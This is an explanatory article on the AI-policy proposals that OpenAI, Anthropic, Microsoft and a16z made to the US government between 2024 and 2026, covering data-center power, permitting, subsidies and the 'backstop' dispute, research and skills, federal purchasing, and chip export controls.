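# What AI companies asked of the US government on national AI strategy

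## Who asked, when, and what each stood to gain

Between July 2024 and late 2025, four American technology businesses published advice to the US government on how to keep the country ahead in artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Microsoft sells software and rents out computing from its data centers. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that invests in startups.

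Most of what they proposed was industrial policy, meaning deliberate government action to build up chosen industries. One form is government support, which lowers a company's costs or risks through money, land, permits, data, purchases or legal protection. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, suggested that the government promise to buy the future output of new infrastructure projects. A project with a guaranteed customer can borrow more easily. Under government direction, by contrast, the government decides what companies may build, sell, disclose or export, or on what terms. Anthropic (2025) asked for direction when it urged Washington to restrict exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China and that the rules of the time did not cover. A company can sincerely welcome direction that falls on someone else, and this restriction would have fallen on Nvidia, since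 Anthropic sells no chips.

### From a startup manifesto to a federal plan

Venture capitalists were the first to ask. a16z's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), published *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July 2024, four months before the presidential election. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for technology startups as opposed to large incumbents. They addressed no particular administration, and promised to back politicians who supported startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party.

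Two further texts came out in the weeks between the election and Donald Trump's second inauguration. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) on 3 January, the first day of the new Congress. Smith wrote openly for the incoming administration. He set out a program of technology, skills and exports, and tied each part to an AI order that Trump had signed in 2019. OpenAI released its Blueprint on 13 January, a week before the inauguration. The Blueprint addressed policymakers generally and announced a gathering in Washington for the end of the month.

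Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 January 2025. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had already revoked.

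The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what the plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on OSTP's behalf on 6 February, allowed each person or institution one reply of at most fifteen pages, due by 15 March. Officials listed about twenty possible topics, from chips and energy to copyright and export controls, but did not ask whether dominance was the right aim. The request took that aim from the executive order, along with the premise that burdensome requirements hold private companies back, and respondents had good reason to write in those terms. OpenAI put the order's sentence about dominance at the top of its letter.

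Anthropic replied on 6 March and was among the first technology companies to publish its answer, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, signed the company's reply on 13 March, and most of its proposals came from the Blueprint. On 14 March, a16z published a summary of its submission in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). Unlike the earlier texts, which were unsolicited, these three answered a formal request. NITRD, the federal office that ran the exercise, published 10,068 replies in its official collection, *Comments Received in Response to* the request, after staff removed duplicates and off-topic submissions.

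The Trump administration published its AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025 under the names of OSTP's director Michael Kratsios, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) reported that the plan contained more than 90 federal actions. All of them are recommendations to federal agencies, and the plan compels neither agencies nor companies to act, as the lawyers Rubin, Damle and colleagues explained in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump issued three executive orders alongside it, and those do bind agencies, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, judged that the plan took up many of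 the public's proposals. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its own reply, in a statement reprinted in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Such overlap is weak evidence of influence, because several large companies had asked for similar things and OSTP had made every respondent agree that the government could reuse its text without attribution.

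The companies kept writing afterwards. OpenAI (2025) sent OSTP another letter on 27 October, calling electricity a "strategic asset", and in December a16z answered a separate federal request about scientific research.

### Four businesses and their needs

OpenAI counted more than 300 million users in January 2025 and more than 400 million by March, but it lacked the money and electricity to run and train models at the scale it planned. Lehane told OSTP that building data centers is "capital-intensive, particularly for newcomers" who must compete with the established cloud giants, which included OpenAI's own partner, Microsoft. In January Trump had announced Stargate, a data-center venture with OpenAI among its backers, and Jones reported its size as $500 billion. With such plans, OpenAI stood to gain from anything that reassured lenders or sped up the building of power lines. It conceded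 in the Blueprint that private markets "may not be enough" to pay for the infrastructure it had in mind.

Anthropic, a direct rival, described itself to OSTP as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country, with customers from large corporations and federal agencies to individual consumers. It too needed computing power, and it feared that a shortage of electricity would push American developers abroad. It also needed a lead over China, and argued that controls on chips, chipmaking tools and some model weights (a model's trained numbers) would slow "adversarial development" of advanced AI. These controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

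Microsoft already had capital. Smith wrote in his essay that the company planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the fiscal year ending June 2025, and GeekWire noted that it had reported $20 billion of capital spending in the first quarter alone. More than half of the $80 billion was for the United States, and the rest had to earn its return elsewhere. Microsoft had also announced that it would invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries over three years, and it was working with G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, to bring data centers to Kenya. A data center in Kenya would be worth little if Washington blocked chip exports there or if local customers had already chosen a Chinese supplier. Smith therefore asked for export rules that would let American companies expand quickly in friendly countries. He did not think the government's main task was to match Chinese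 subsidies with public money.

The stake of a16z is less direct, because the firm makes its money from other companies' success. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes a16z as the manager of funds invested in numerous AI developers. Legal costs weigh most on young companies with little revenue, and Ramaswamy and colleagues observed that some startups have no lawyer on staff. Andreessen and Horowitz were even franker about the firm's stake in their 2024 manifesto, where they objected to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains because it would "absolutely kill" both startups and the venture capital industry. They also complained that regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups. Such sales are one way venture investors get paid, which helps explain why a firm campaigning against Big Tech would defend them.

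The companies' interests help explain which problems each one noticed. They also explain why Microsoft and Anthropic could both cite competition with China yet take opposite positions on exports, a split that Jones remarked on at the time. But these interests don't refute anybody's argument. Whether restricting the H20 would slow Chinese developers depends on what the chip can do, how easily smugglers can move it and how fast Chinese factories can replace it, regardless of who proposed the restriction.

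### One rival, several lessons

All four companies base their arguments on that competition. Each argues that AI will decide a large part of economic and military strength, that China's government means to take the lead, that bad American policy could let it, and that Washington should therefore adopt the policy the company recommends. The first three claims hardly vary from one company to the next. They establish urgency but are compatible with almost any conclusion, including spending more, regulating less or controlling exports more tightly, so each company needs separate reasons for the particular policy it recommends.

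Companies used the same Chinese model to support different requests. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download for free. Lehane judged it no better than several American models but took it as proof that the US lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state laws, among other things. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the country would fall behind if it failed to give startups a fair chance. Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was plain. It concluded that the government needed the capacity to test powerful models, both foreign and domestic.

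*America crafts an AI action plan*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, accused the companies of using DeepSeek's success to push a controversial wishlist. The dates partly support this. OpenAI had proposed federal relief from state rules in its Blueprint a week before R1 came out, and a16z's complaints about regulators go back to the previous summer, when its manifesto focused mostly on incumbents and hostile agencies and mentioned China in a single phrase. DeepSeek made these old requests sound more urgent, though they might still have been good ones.

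Lehane's list of China's four advantages has a similar slant. Two are Chinese strengths: the power to marshal energy, talent and money quickly, and the Belt and Road program of infrastructure projects abroad. The other two, American state laws and the copyright rules of democratic countries, are things OpenAI wanted changed anyway. Lehane said they burden American developers more than Chinese ones.

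In the Blueprint, OpenAI also estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that any of it the United States failed to attract would flow to Chinese-backed projects. The estimate came from OpenAI's own earlier work. The warning is doubtful, since investors who pass over the United States can choose France or the Gulf, or stay out of AI altogether.

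Smith wrote before R1 appeared and drew on the older case of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Huawei sold subsidized products across the developing world until they became the core of many national networks, and by 2020 Washington was treating them as a security problem. Smith expected AI to follow the same pattern, with the fastest mover winning because countries tend to stay with the platform they adopt first. The parallel is stronger for data centers, which last for decades, than for AI models, which customers can replace much more easily.

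### Cars, electricity and a country of geniuses

Each company also had a picture of what kind of thing AI is, and much of its program follows from the picture.

In the foreword to its Blueprint, OpenAI compared AI to the car. Europeans invented the car, it wrote, but Britain stunted the new industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited vehicles to four miles an hour and required a person to walk ahead with a flag. By contrast, it said, American officials built roads, and the United States became the center of the world's car industry. The comparison suits OpenAI because it supports requests for both lighter rules and public works. The history is rough, since Parliament passed the act two decades before the first practical petrol cars, with heavy steam engines in mind. The interstate highway law that OpenAI later cited as a model dates from 1956, long after Detroit had come to dominate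 the industry. OpenAI still supported some rules, adding that AI developers should follow standards, as drivers do to keep the roads safe.

Smith compared AI to electricity, which he called a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across a whole economy. He repeated the comparison before the Senate in May (Smith 2025, *Winning the AI Race*). He argued that countries gained from such technologies by teaching large numbers of people to use them. Britain did this through technical associations and apprenticeships for ironworking, and the United States through land-grant colleges, which trained mechanical engineers in the age of machine tools. The lesson is to invest patiently in skills and distribute the product widely, and Smith spoke of foundations for the next quarter century.

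Anthropic's timeline was much shorter. It told OSTP that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, within Trump's term. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface a human worker can, pursue complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. It called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If such systems were two years away, a lead of a year or so over China could matter enormously, and it made sense to give up some chip sales to protect it. But if AI was going to spread over decades, as electricity did, the same lead mattered much less, and Smith's worry about losing foreign customers deserved more weight.

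## Power, permits and public money for data centers

### How much power

A data center's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run, so the companies stated their needs in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. One GW is roughly enough to power a small American city, according to OpenAI's September 2025 infrastructure plan, *Electrons Are Destiny*.

In March 2025 Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 GW of additional power for the AI industry by 2027. It expected that by then, training a single frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, would take networked computing clusters drawing about 5 GW. It also expected several developers to be training models at once and to need more power to run the finished models for customers.

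Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, published in July 2025, pushed the schedule back. It projected that one training run would need 2 GW in 2027 and would not reach 5 GW until 2028. A handful of companies working at that scale would together need 20 to 25 GW, and running models would take about as much again or more. The total was still at least 50 GW, but the deadline was now 2028, and the figure covered all AI capacity in the country rather than an addition to it.

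In the October letter to OSTP, Lehane (2025) set a larger target for the whole economy, asking for 100 GW of new capacity every year. That would be enough to replace retiring plants and meet ordinary demand as well as AI's. OpenAI had promised 10 GW in total through its Stargate program.

Anthropic's 50 GW is about 4% of the US power system's capacity of 1,251 GW. OpenAI's 100 GW a year would add 8% annually and is about twice the 51 GW that the country added in 2024. China added 429 GW that year, and Lehane called the difference an "electron gap". The comparison overstates China's lead somewhat, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which generate less electricity per gigawatt over a year than gas or nuclear plants.

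By late 2026 the 5 GW training run looked far off. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing power in September, less than a fifth of 5 GW. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A 5 GW cluster of about 3.6 million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, could perform 10^26 operations in roughly 20 hours. This assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

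The larger target could still be justified. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, so the largest single site understates the power they can use. They also need power to run models for customers and for experiments that never become products. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the argument for 50 GW now depends much more on serving customers and running experiments than on the giant training runs that Anthropic put first.

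### Permits, power lines and priority orders

Anthropic blamed much of the expected shortage on slow approvals. A developer needs land-use and environmental permits for the data center, the power plant and the transmission line between them. State utility commissions must approve the line, and a utility must agree to connect the plant to the grid, a process that typically took four to six years. Since a gigawatt-scale data center could take two years to build, Anthropic estimated that developers needed nearly all of these approvals by 2026 to open in 2028.

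Anthropic's main proposal for avoiding the delay was to build on federal land, where state and local zoning does not apply. Projects there still need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve, but the president's agencies run that review and can speed it up. Anthropic wanted them to study the general effects of data centers once, before anyone had picked a site, and to use more "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole classes of low-impact projects from detailed study.

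OpenAI's January Blueprint proposed AI Economic Zones, areas that local, state and federal governments would set up with the industry to issue faster permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. It gave no further detail. In the company's March reply to OSTP, Lehane (2025) added NEPA exclusions, a possible national security waiver, and financial support through tax incentives or credit enhancements, such as loan guarantees, which reduce lenders' risk and make borrowing cheaper.

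Both companies also wanted the federal government to overrule states on power lines. The country built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year in 2010–2014. Lehane asked for a National Transmission Highway Act in March, and in October he asked for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to have more authority to approve lines that states hold up. Anthropic pointed to existing laws that let the Department of Energy become a partner in a line and approve it in place of state regulators. It suggested using these laws for short lines within a state, and charging developers instead of household customers.

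The requests under the Defense Production Act went further. Title I of the act lets the president require companies to fill chosen orders first. In March, Lehane proposed using it for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear for data centers, and by September OpenAI had added batteries, backup generators, electrical steel and solar equipment. The government would be directing manufacturers to serve data centers before other customers. Some equipment already takes years to arrive, so a town utility waiting for a transformer could wait even longer, but OpenAI did not discuss those buyers.

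Anthropic proposed using Title I for a different purpose, to make utilities connect training sites to the grid. It called this a last resort and conceded that it could be difficult operationally and politically.

In return, OpenAI offered to be flexible about when its data centers use power. Utilities build grids for the few hours when demand is highest, so a customer that can cut back in those hours needs less new equipment. OpenAI committed to working with power companies on this and said it was designing systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. It asked regulators to connect flexible data centers sooner. This is a real exchange, since the company would give up computing time during peak demand.

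The administration accepted much of what the companies had asked for on permitting. The AI Action Plan recommended creating new NEPA exclusions for data centers, making federal land available for data centers and their power plants, and considering a nationwide Clean Water Act permit, which Anthropic had also suggested. It set no target in gigawatts. Trump's accompanying order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), turned several of these ideas into instructions to agencies. He also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to fund large projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. In October the Department of Energy urged FERC to write standard rules for connecting very large customers, which Lehane welcomed.

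### How public backing makes a data center cheaper

Lenders charge more when they doubt that a borrower will repay. A data center costs billions before it earns anything, its chips age quickly, and its income depends on customers who may leave. Public backing can reduce lenders' doubt or the sum the developer has to raise.

The figures below are invented and describe a data center that costs $10 billion. The yearly cost is the interest on the loan plus a 15% return for the owners. It leaves out repayment of the loan.

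| Support | Loan | Owners' money | Yearly cost | What the government could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion at 9% | $4 billion | $1.14 billion | Nothing |
| Offtake commitment | $7 billion at 8% | $3 billion | $1.01 billion | The price of computing it turns out not to need |
| Loan guarantee | $8 billion at 5% | $2 billion | $0.70 billion | Up to $8 billion, if the project fails |
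| 35% tax credit | $3.9 billion at 9% | $2.6 billion | $0.74 billion | $3.5 billion, whether or not the project fails |

A bank will lend more, and at a lower rate, to a project with an offtake commitment, which is a promise to buy the project's output. The debt then replaces some of the owners' money, which costs more. A loan guarantee has a stronger effect because the government pays if the developer defaults, so the bank has much less reason to care whether the data center succeeds. A tax credit returns part of the building cost to the owner but does not change the bank's risk. For simplicity, the table treats that money as available from the start, though it arrives after the project opens.

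A guarantee looks free in the year the government grants it, and may stay free. The tax credit costs money every time.

### From "backstops" to a tax credit

Over 2025, OpenAI changed what it asked the government to support. In its January Blueprint, it asked for "federal backstops for high-value AI public works". A backstop is a government promise to bear losses if a project or borrower fails. OpenAI proposed using offtake commitments and credit enhancements, and gave new energy sources as its example of what they would pay for.

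In March, straight after complaining about the cost of building data centers, Lehane wrote of "government offtake and guarantees", which he presented as support for ideas the administration had already put forward. The government would get computing for its own use, and investors would be assured of demand. In September OpenAI backed wider federal loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips "at scale". It argued that guaranteed buyers would encourage manufacturers to build factories in the United States, and listed cheaper financing for the AI companies among the benefits.

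The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC) is a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of building a semiconductor factory. In the October letter, Lehane asked OSTP to work with Congress to extend it to AI data centers, AI servers, grid components and chipmakers' suppliers. Lehane also requested grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and producers of materials such as copper and electrical steel.

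Reports of this request disagreed on the size of the credit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks US to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gave 25%, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gave 35%. Congress set the rate at 25% in 2022 and raised it in 2025 to 35% for property that enters service after 31 December 2025, as Leddy explained in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. New data centers would therefore have qualified for the higher rate. Lehane also praised the administration for "extending" the credit, but the 2025 law did not change its end date of 31 December 2026.

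Lehane said planned investment at the announced Stargate sites exceeded $400 billion over three years. The credit would have come to $140 billion if all of that had qualified, but some costs, such as land, would not have counted.

None of the other companies asked for as much financial support. Microsoft could pay for its own data centers, while Anthropic asked for loan guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, who hesitated to expand in case AI's demand for power faded. Anthropic's plan would also expose taxpayers to some of the risk of an AI slump, but the factories they backed would make equipment that any utility can use.

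### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government for financing. Friar said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and allow more debt for each dollar of the owners' money. When the interviewer asked whether this meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", Friar answered "Exactly", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. Later that day Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments.

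David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would take its place, according to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said a backstop was not on the table. Yet Trump's July order had listed loan guarantees as one kind of support that large data centers might receive. Refusing to rescue a failing company is compatible with that order, but ruling out every financial backstop is harder to reconcile with it.

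In a 6 November post excerpted in CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against yearly revenue running at just over $20 billion, and wrote that if OpenAI could not fix its failures, the market should let it fail. He was open to two kinds of public help: guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which OpenAI had discussed, and computing centers that governments would build and own for themselves.

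No one contradicted Altman's statement that OpenAI did not have guarantees, but his statement that it did not want them is hard to reconcile with what the company had written. In March it had supported guarantees in a passage about paying for data centers, and in September it wanted them for AI companies that buy chips, which are among a data center's biggest costs. Altman mentioned only the factories that make chips. His denial could be defended on the ground that OpenAI had asked on behalf of the whole industry and never for "OpenAI datacenters" by name, but OpenAI was an obvious beneficiary, so it is more natural to read the post as a retreat.

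On 7 November, Altman repeated the request to expand the Chips Act tax credit, according to DZRH News' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025).

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November. She suspected OpenAI of tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that Washington would have to step in, and cited the company's loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of the year. She was right that OpenAI wanted the AMIC for data centers, but wrong, or at least imprecise, in adding that it had asked for Defense Production Act loan guarantees or grants to prop them up. In the October letter she cited, Lehane sought that money for manufacturers and raw materials. Data centers would have gained indirectly, through quicker deliveries. The September plan would have supported her claim better.

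The White House did not reply, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. In January, Warren asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman similar questions.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), a column published on the day of Warren's first letter, was more sharply critical. It treated the tax credit as a more ambitious request than a bailout, and argued that taxpayers were already underwriting the AI boom while its demands for energy and land strained state and local budgets. Altman had earlier defended OpenAI in a post quoted in TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy*, arguing that helping American supply chains and manufacturing is different from guaranteeing one company's loans. That defense is fair for transformers and steel, which other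 industries also need, but weaker for AI data centers, because the credit would go directly to the companies building them.

### What had come of it by late 2026

OpenAI next asked for government-owned computing, for which Altman had made an exception. In May 2026 Lehane (2026) urged the leaders of Congress to secure "strategic compute", a standing supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff on which the government could run frontier models for national security. Lehane compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but did not propose an amount. The government would own or control what it paid for, so this would be a purchase rather than a guarantee of OpenAI's debts, though OpenAI would gain a customer able to run its largest models. The comparison with oil is weak because crude can be stored underground for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. Lehane's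 requirement that the supply be "refreshable" implies that Congress would have to keep buying.

The companies meanwhile made promises about electricity bills. Microsoft said in *Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the costs of serving its data centers. OpenAI promised to cover its own energy costs at the Stargate sites, and Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers require. These promises address the complaint that households subsidize AI through their power bills, but they do not concern federal tax money.

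Congress had not changed the credit as OpenAI wanted. In August 2026 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee called for an extension of the AMIC. The two pending bills that Leddy described would widen it to chip materials and chipmaking in space, but not to data centers. On 19 November Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a five-year extension. It was still before the Finance Committee on 27 November, when *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), a Korean news article, reported on it.

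By then subsidies for data centers had become a political liability. In October a bipartisan group of House members was looking into credits for Meta's data centers. Wu (2026), in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, called the inquiry the latest sign of Congress responding to a voter backlash. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, regarded even the existing AMIC as a data center subsidy and urged Congress to let it lapse. Unless Congress changes the law, chip factories that break ground after 31 December 2026 will not get the credit.

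## Research, skills, government purchasing and exports

Microsoft did not need public money for its data centers, and Brad Smith made the fullest case for limited government support. In the company's January 2025 essay, he asked Washington to fund basic research, help Americans learn to use AI, and let American companies sell it quickly to friendly countries, with private companies doing most of the rest.

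### Research and shared computing

Smith described American innovation since the Second World War as a division of labor. Academics do most of the basic research, often with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and publish what they find. Companies then pay to turn the findings into products. The case for public funding is that companies on their own pay for too little basic research, because they can't easily profit from a published discovery that rivals may use for free. Microsoft has its own research division, but it also benefits from discoveries and graduates that taxpayers paid for.

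Smith asked for more NSF funding without naming an amount. Smith repeated the request to the Senate in May 2025, six days after the administration released a budget proposal that would have cut the NSF's funding by more than half.

a16z and OpenAI paid more attention to computing power, which few universities or young startups can afford at scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers computing, data and tools for evaluating models. Their precedent was the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which they credited with the first web browser. Earlier browsers existed, but the center's Mosaic, released in 1993, made the web popular. One of its programmers was Marc Andreessen, who later co-founded a16z. The example fits Smith's account of public research feeding private products. It also suggests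 who would gain from the institute, since startups that a16z invests in could use it.

OpenAI supported a National AI Research Resource, a federal pool of computing, data and models for researchers, but did not mention one in its March letter to OSTP. It instead proposed "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities", an obligation on its own industry in a letter that mostly asked for help or for relief from rules. Under this proposal, one state might set up a center for AI in agriculture and another for AI in power production.

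Lehane did not define "meaningful amounts" or specify which companies would have to contribute, or whether they could provide access to their own models instead of computing power. A university could use raw computing to train models and study how they work, whereas free ChatGPT accounts would cost OpenAI less and teach students to use its product. A flat requirement would also burden a small developer that rents its chips more than a company that owns data centers, so a16z's taxpayer-funded institute would suit startups better.

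The AI Action Plan recommended a lasting organization for the National AI Research Resource and voluntary partnerships with technology companies to widen researchers' access to computing and models.

### Skills

Smith wanted a national AI talent strategy. Under it, most people would learn enough to use AI at work, as they use laptops now, and some would train further at community colleges, at universities or on the job. In return, Microsoft would train 2.5 million Americans in 2025. Some of its training uses products it owns, including LinkedIn Learning and Minecraft Education, and workers who learn on a company's tools may well buy them later.

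In his May testimony, Smith said a more immediate shortage, of skilled workers such as electricians and pipefitters, was perhaps the biggest single obstacle to expanding data centers. Microsoft estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade. Smith suggested directing existing apprenticeship money to regions with large AI projects and reviving shop classes in high schools. He also asked for a lead agency to guide each project through federal permitting, and for government data that developers could use to train models.

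OpenAI's Lehane proposed letting families use 529 plans, which are tax-favored education savings accounts, to pay for more training for construction workers, electricians and heating and cooling technicians. Lehane also wanted the government to digitize its paper records, and suggested that developers who used the data could help agencies design better policies.

Trump had signed orders on AI education and the skilled trades before the May hearing, and Smith praised both. The companies and the administration hardly disagreed on skills, partly because no one's sales were at risk.

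### The government as customer and strategist

Anthropic proposed the broadest purchasing program. It wanted the administration to identify everywhere federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add suitable AI tools to that work. It suggested looking first at large programs such as tax processing, veterans' health care and Social Security, where backlogs and delays affect many people. The White House would then include money for substantial purchases in the president's budget.

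A survey designed to find uses for AI will probably find many. To guide spending well, it would also have to record where AI makes serious mistakes or saves little time. Smith gave the Senate some evidence of savings, though it was self-reported. Participants in a six-week pilot at the Texas Department of Transportation said they saved an average of 12 hours a week, almost a third of a 40-hour week.

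OpenAI focused on the delay before federal agencies can buy cloud software, which generally needs approval under FedRAMP, the government's security program. It said the wait was 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers, and saw no clear evidence that the extra time protected government data better. It proposed a faster approval process based on fixed criteria, and possibly a temporary waiver that would let agencies test new tools on real data about a year sooner.

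Some of the suggested criteria, such as an outside audit and a recent test by hired hackers, concern security. Another would require the supplier to have its own model in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. A benchmark score doesn't measure how well a company guards data, and a startup that builds on someone else's model would be excluded however secure its product was. Lehane also wanted agencies to buy from frontier AI labs and "not just their legacy IT providers", a description that fits Microsoft.

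OpenAI's request for custom national security models would give the government a larger role. Lehane wanted agencies to pay for models trained on classified data, for work such as analyzing satellite imagery or classified nuclear tasks, where no commercial market exists. An agency that commissions a classified model decides what the company builds, what data the model learns from and where it runs, whereas a buyer of ordinary chatbot accounts chooses among existing products. Lehane asked for the money early so that suppliers could secure chips and begin construction, and OpenAI repeated this idea in its 2026 call for strategic compute. The government's orders would also shape which abilities and data centers the industry developed. The government could become dependent on a supplier, since replacing the only supplier of a classified model would be slow.

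Anthropic suggested using federal contracts to reward AI companies for stronger security. This would be a mild form of government direction, because a company could avoid the terms by not selling to the government.

The Action Plan came close to Anthropic's proposal on everyday use. It recommended that agencies give access to frontier language models, as far as practicable, to every employee whose work could benefit.

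### Three positions on chip exports

The companies disagreed most over export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1, made up of close allies, could buy AI chips fairly freely. Tier 2 countries faced caps, and Tier 3, which included China and other countries under US arms embargoes, stayed largely shut out. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

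Anthropic asked the government to tighten export limits to cover Nvidia's H20 chip, which it considered worse than the H100 for initial training but excellent at generating text. A chip that generates text quickly can help not only to run a finished model but also to improve one through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well.

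Anthropic was also worried about smuggling. The diffusion rule let buyers in Tier 2 order fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and these orders did not count against the caps. Thirty buyers ordering 1,699 chips each could bring in 50,970 chips, worth about $1.2 billion, without any review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold but did not propose a number. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Finally, it asked for more enforcement funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. These measures would mainly have restricted Nvidia's sales and the plans of cloud companies in the affected countries.

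OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but admit more countries to the first. Lehane saw the whole world, apart from China and its few allies, as a potential market, and argued that Washington should help as much of it as possible commit to American AI. Countries that adopted "democratic AI principles" and posed a low risk of diversion would join Tier 1. Tier 2 would contain only countries that had failed to prevent chip diversion, and they could move up by improving their controls. This would give governments a reason to police smuggling, which a cap based on geography does not. The requirement to adopt democratic principles is weaker, since a government can promise to use AI in ways that promote freedom and then use it for surveillance.

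Lehane's plan would have restricted chip sales to China and to countries with poor records. It would also have hurt Huawei, because Lehane wanted allies to ban its AI chips. The letter suggested extending the China controls to chips needed for reinforcement learning and for running models at scale, a description that fits the H20. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed more about China than about other countries.

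Smith's first priority was speed. He asked the administration to drop the rule's caps on Tier 2 countries but keep its security standards for data centers. Tier 2 included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, home of Microsoft's partner G42, and customers there feared losing access to American chips. Smith's best evidence was Huawei's rise. He saw early signs that China was repeating the strategy behind it by offering developing countries subsidized access to chips.

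Smith thought the government's main task was to let companies expand, since China would struggle to match American private capital. Microsoft was working with the investment firms BlackRock and MGX to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure. His argument is persuasive for the Gulf or Poland, where customers can pay, but less so for poor countries, where a sale may depend on a subsidy. Smith conceded that development banks and foreign aid might have a role there.

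Smith's policy would still have blocked sales to China, and it would have excluded data center operators that could not meet the security standards. Microsoft said its own data centers met the US government's highest security standards.

The Huawei argument also depends on China having chips to spare. Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. A country that short of good chips could hardly supply much of the world that year. But if restrictions last, customers who can't buy American chips could turn to Chinese suppliers, and their money could help pay for the factories that end China's shortage.

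### From the H20 to the H200

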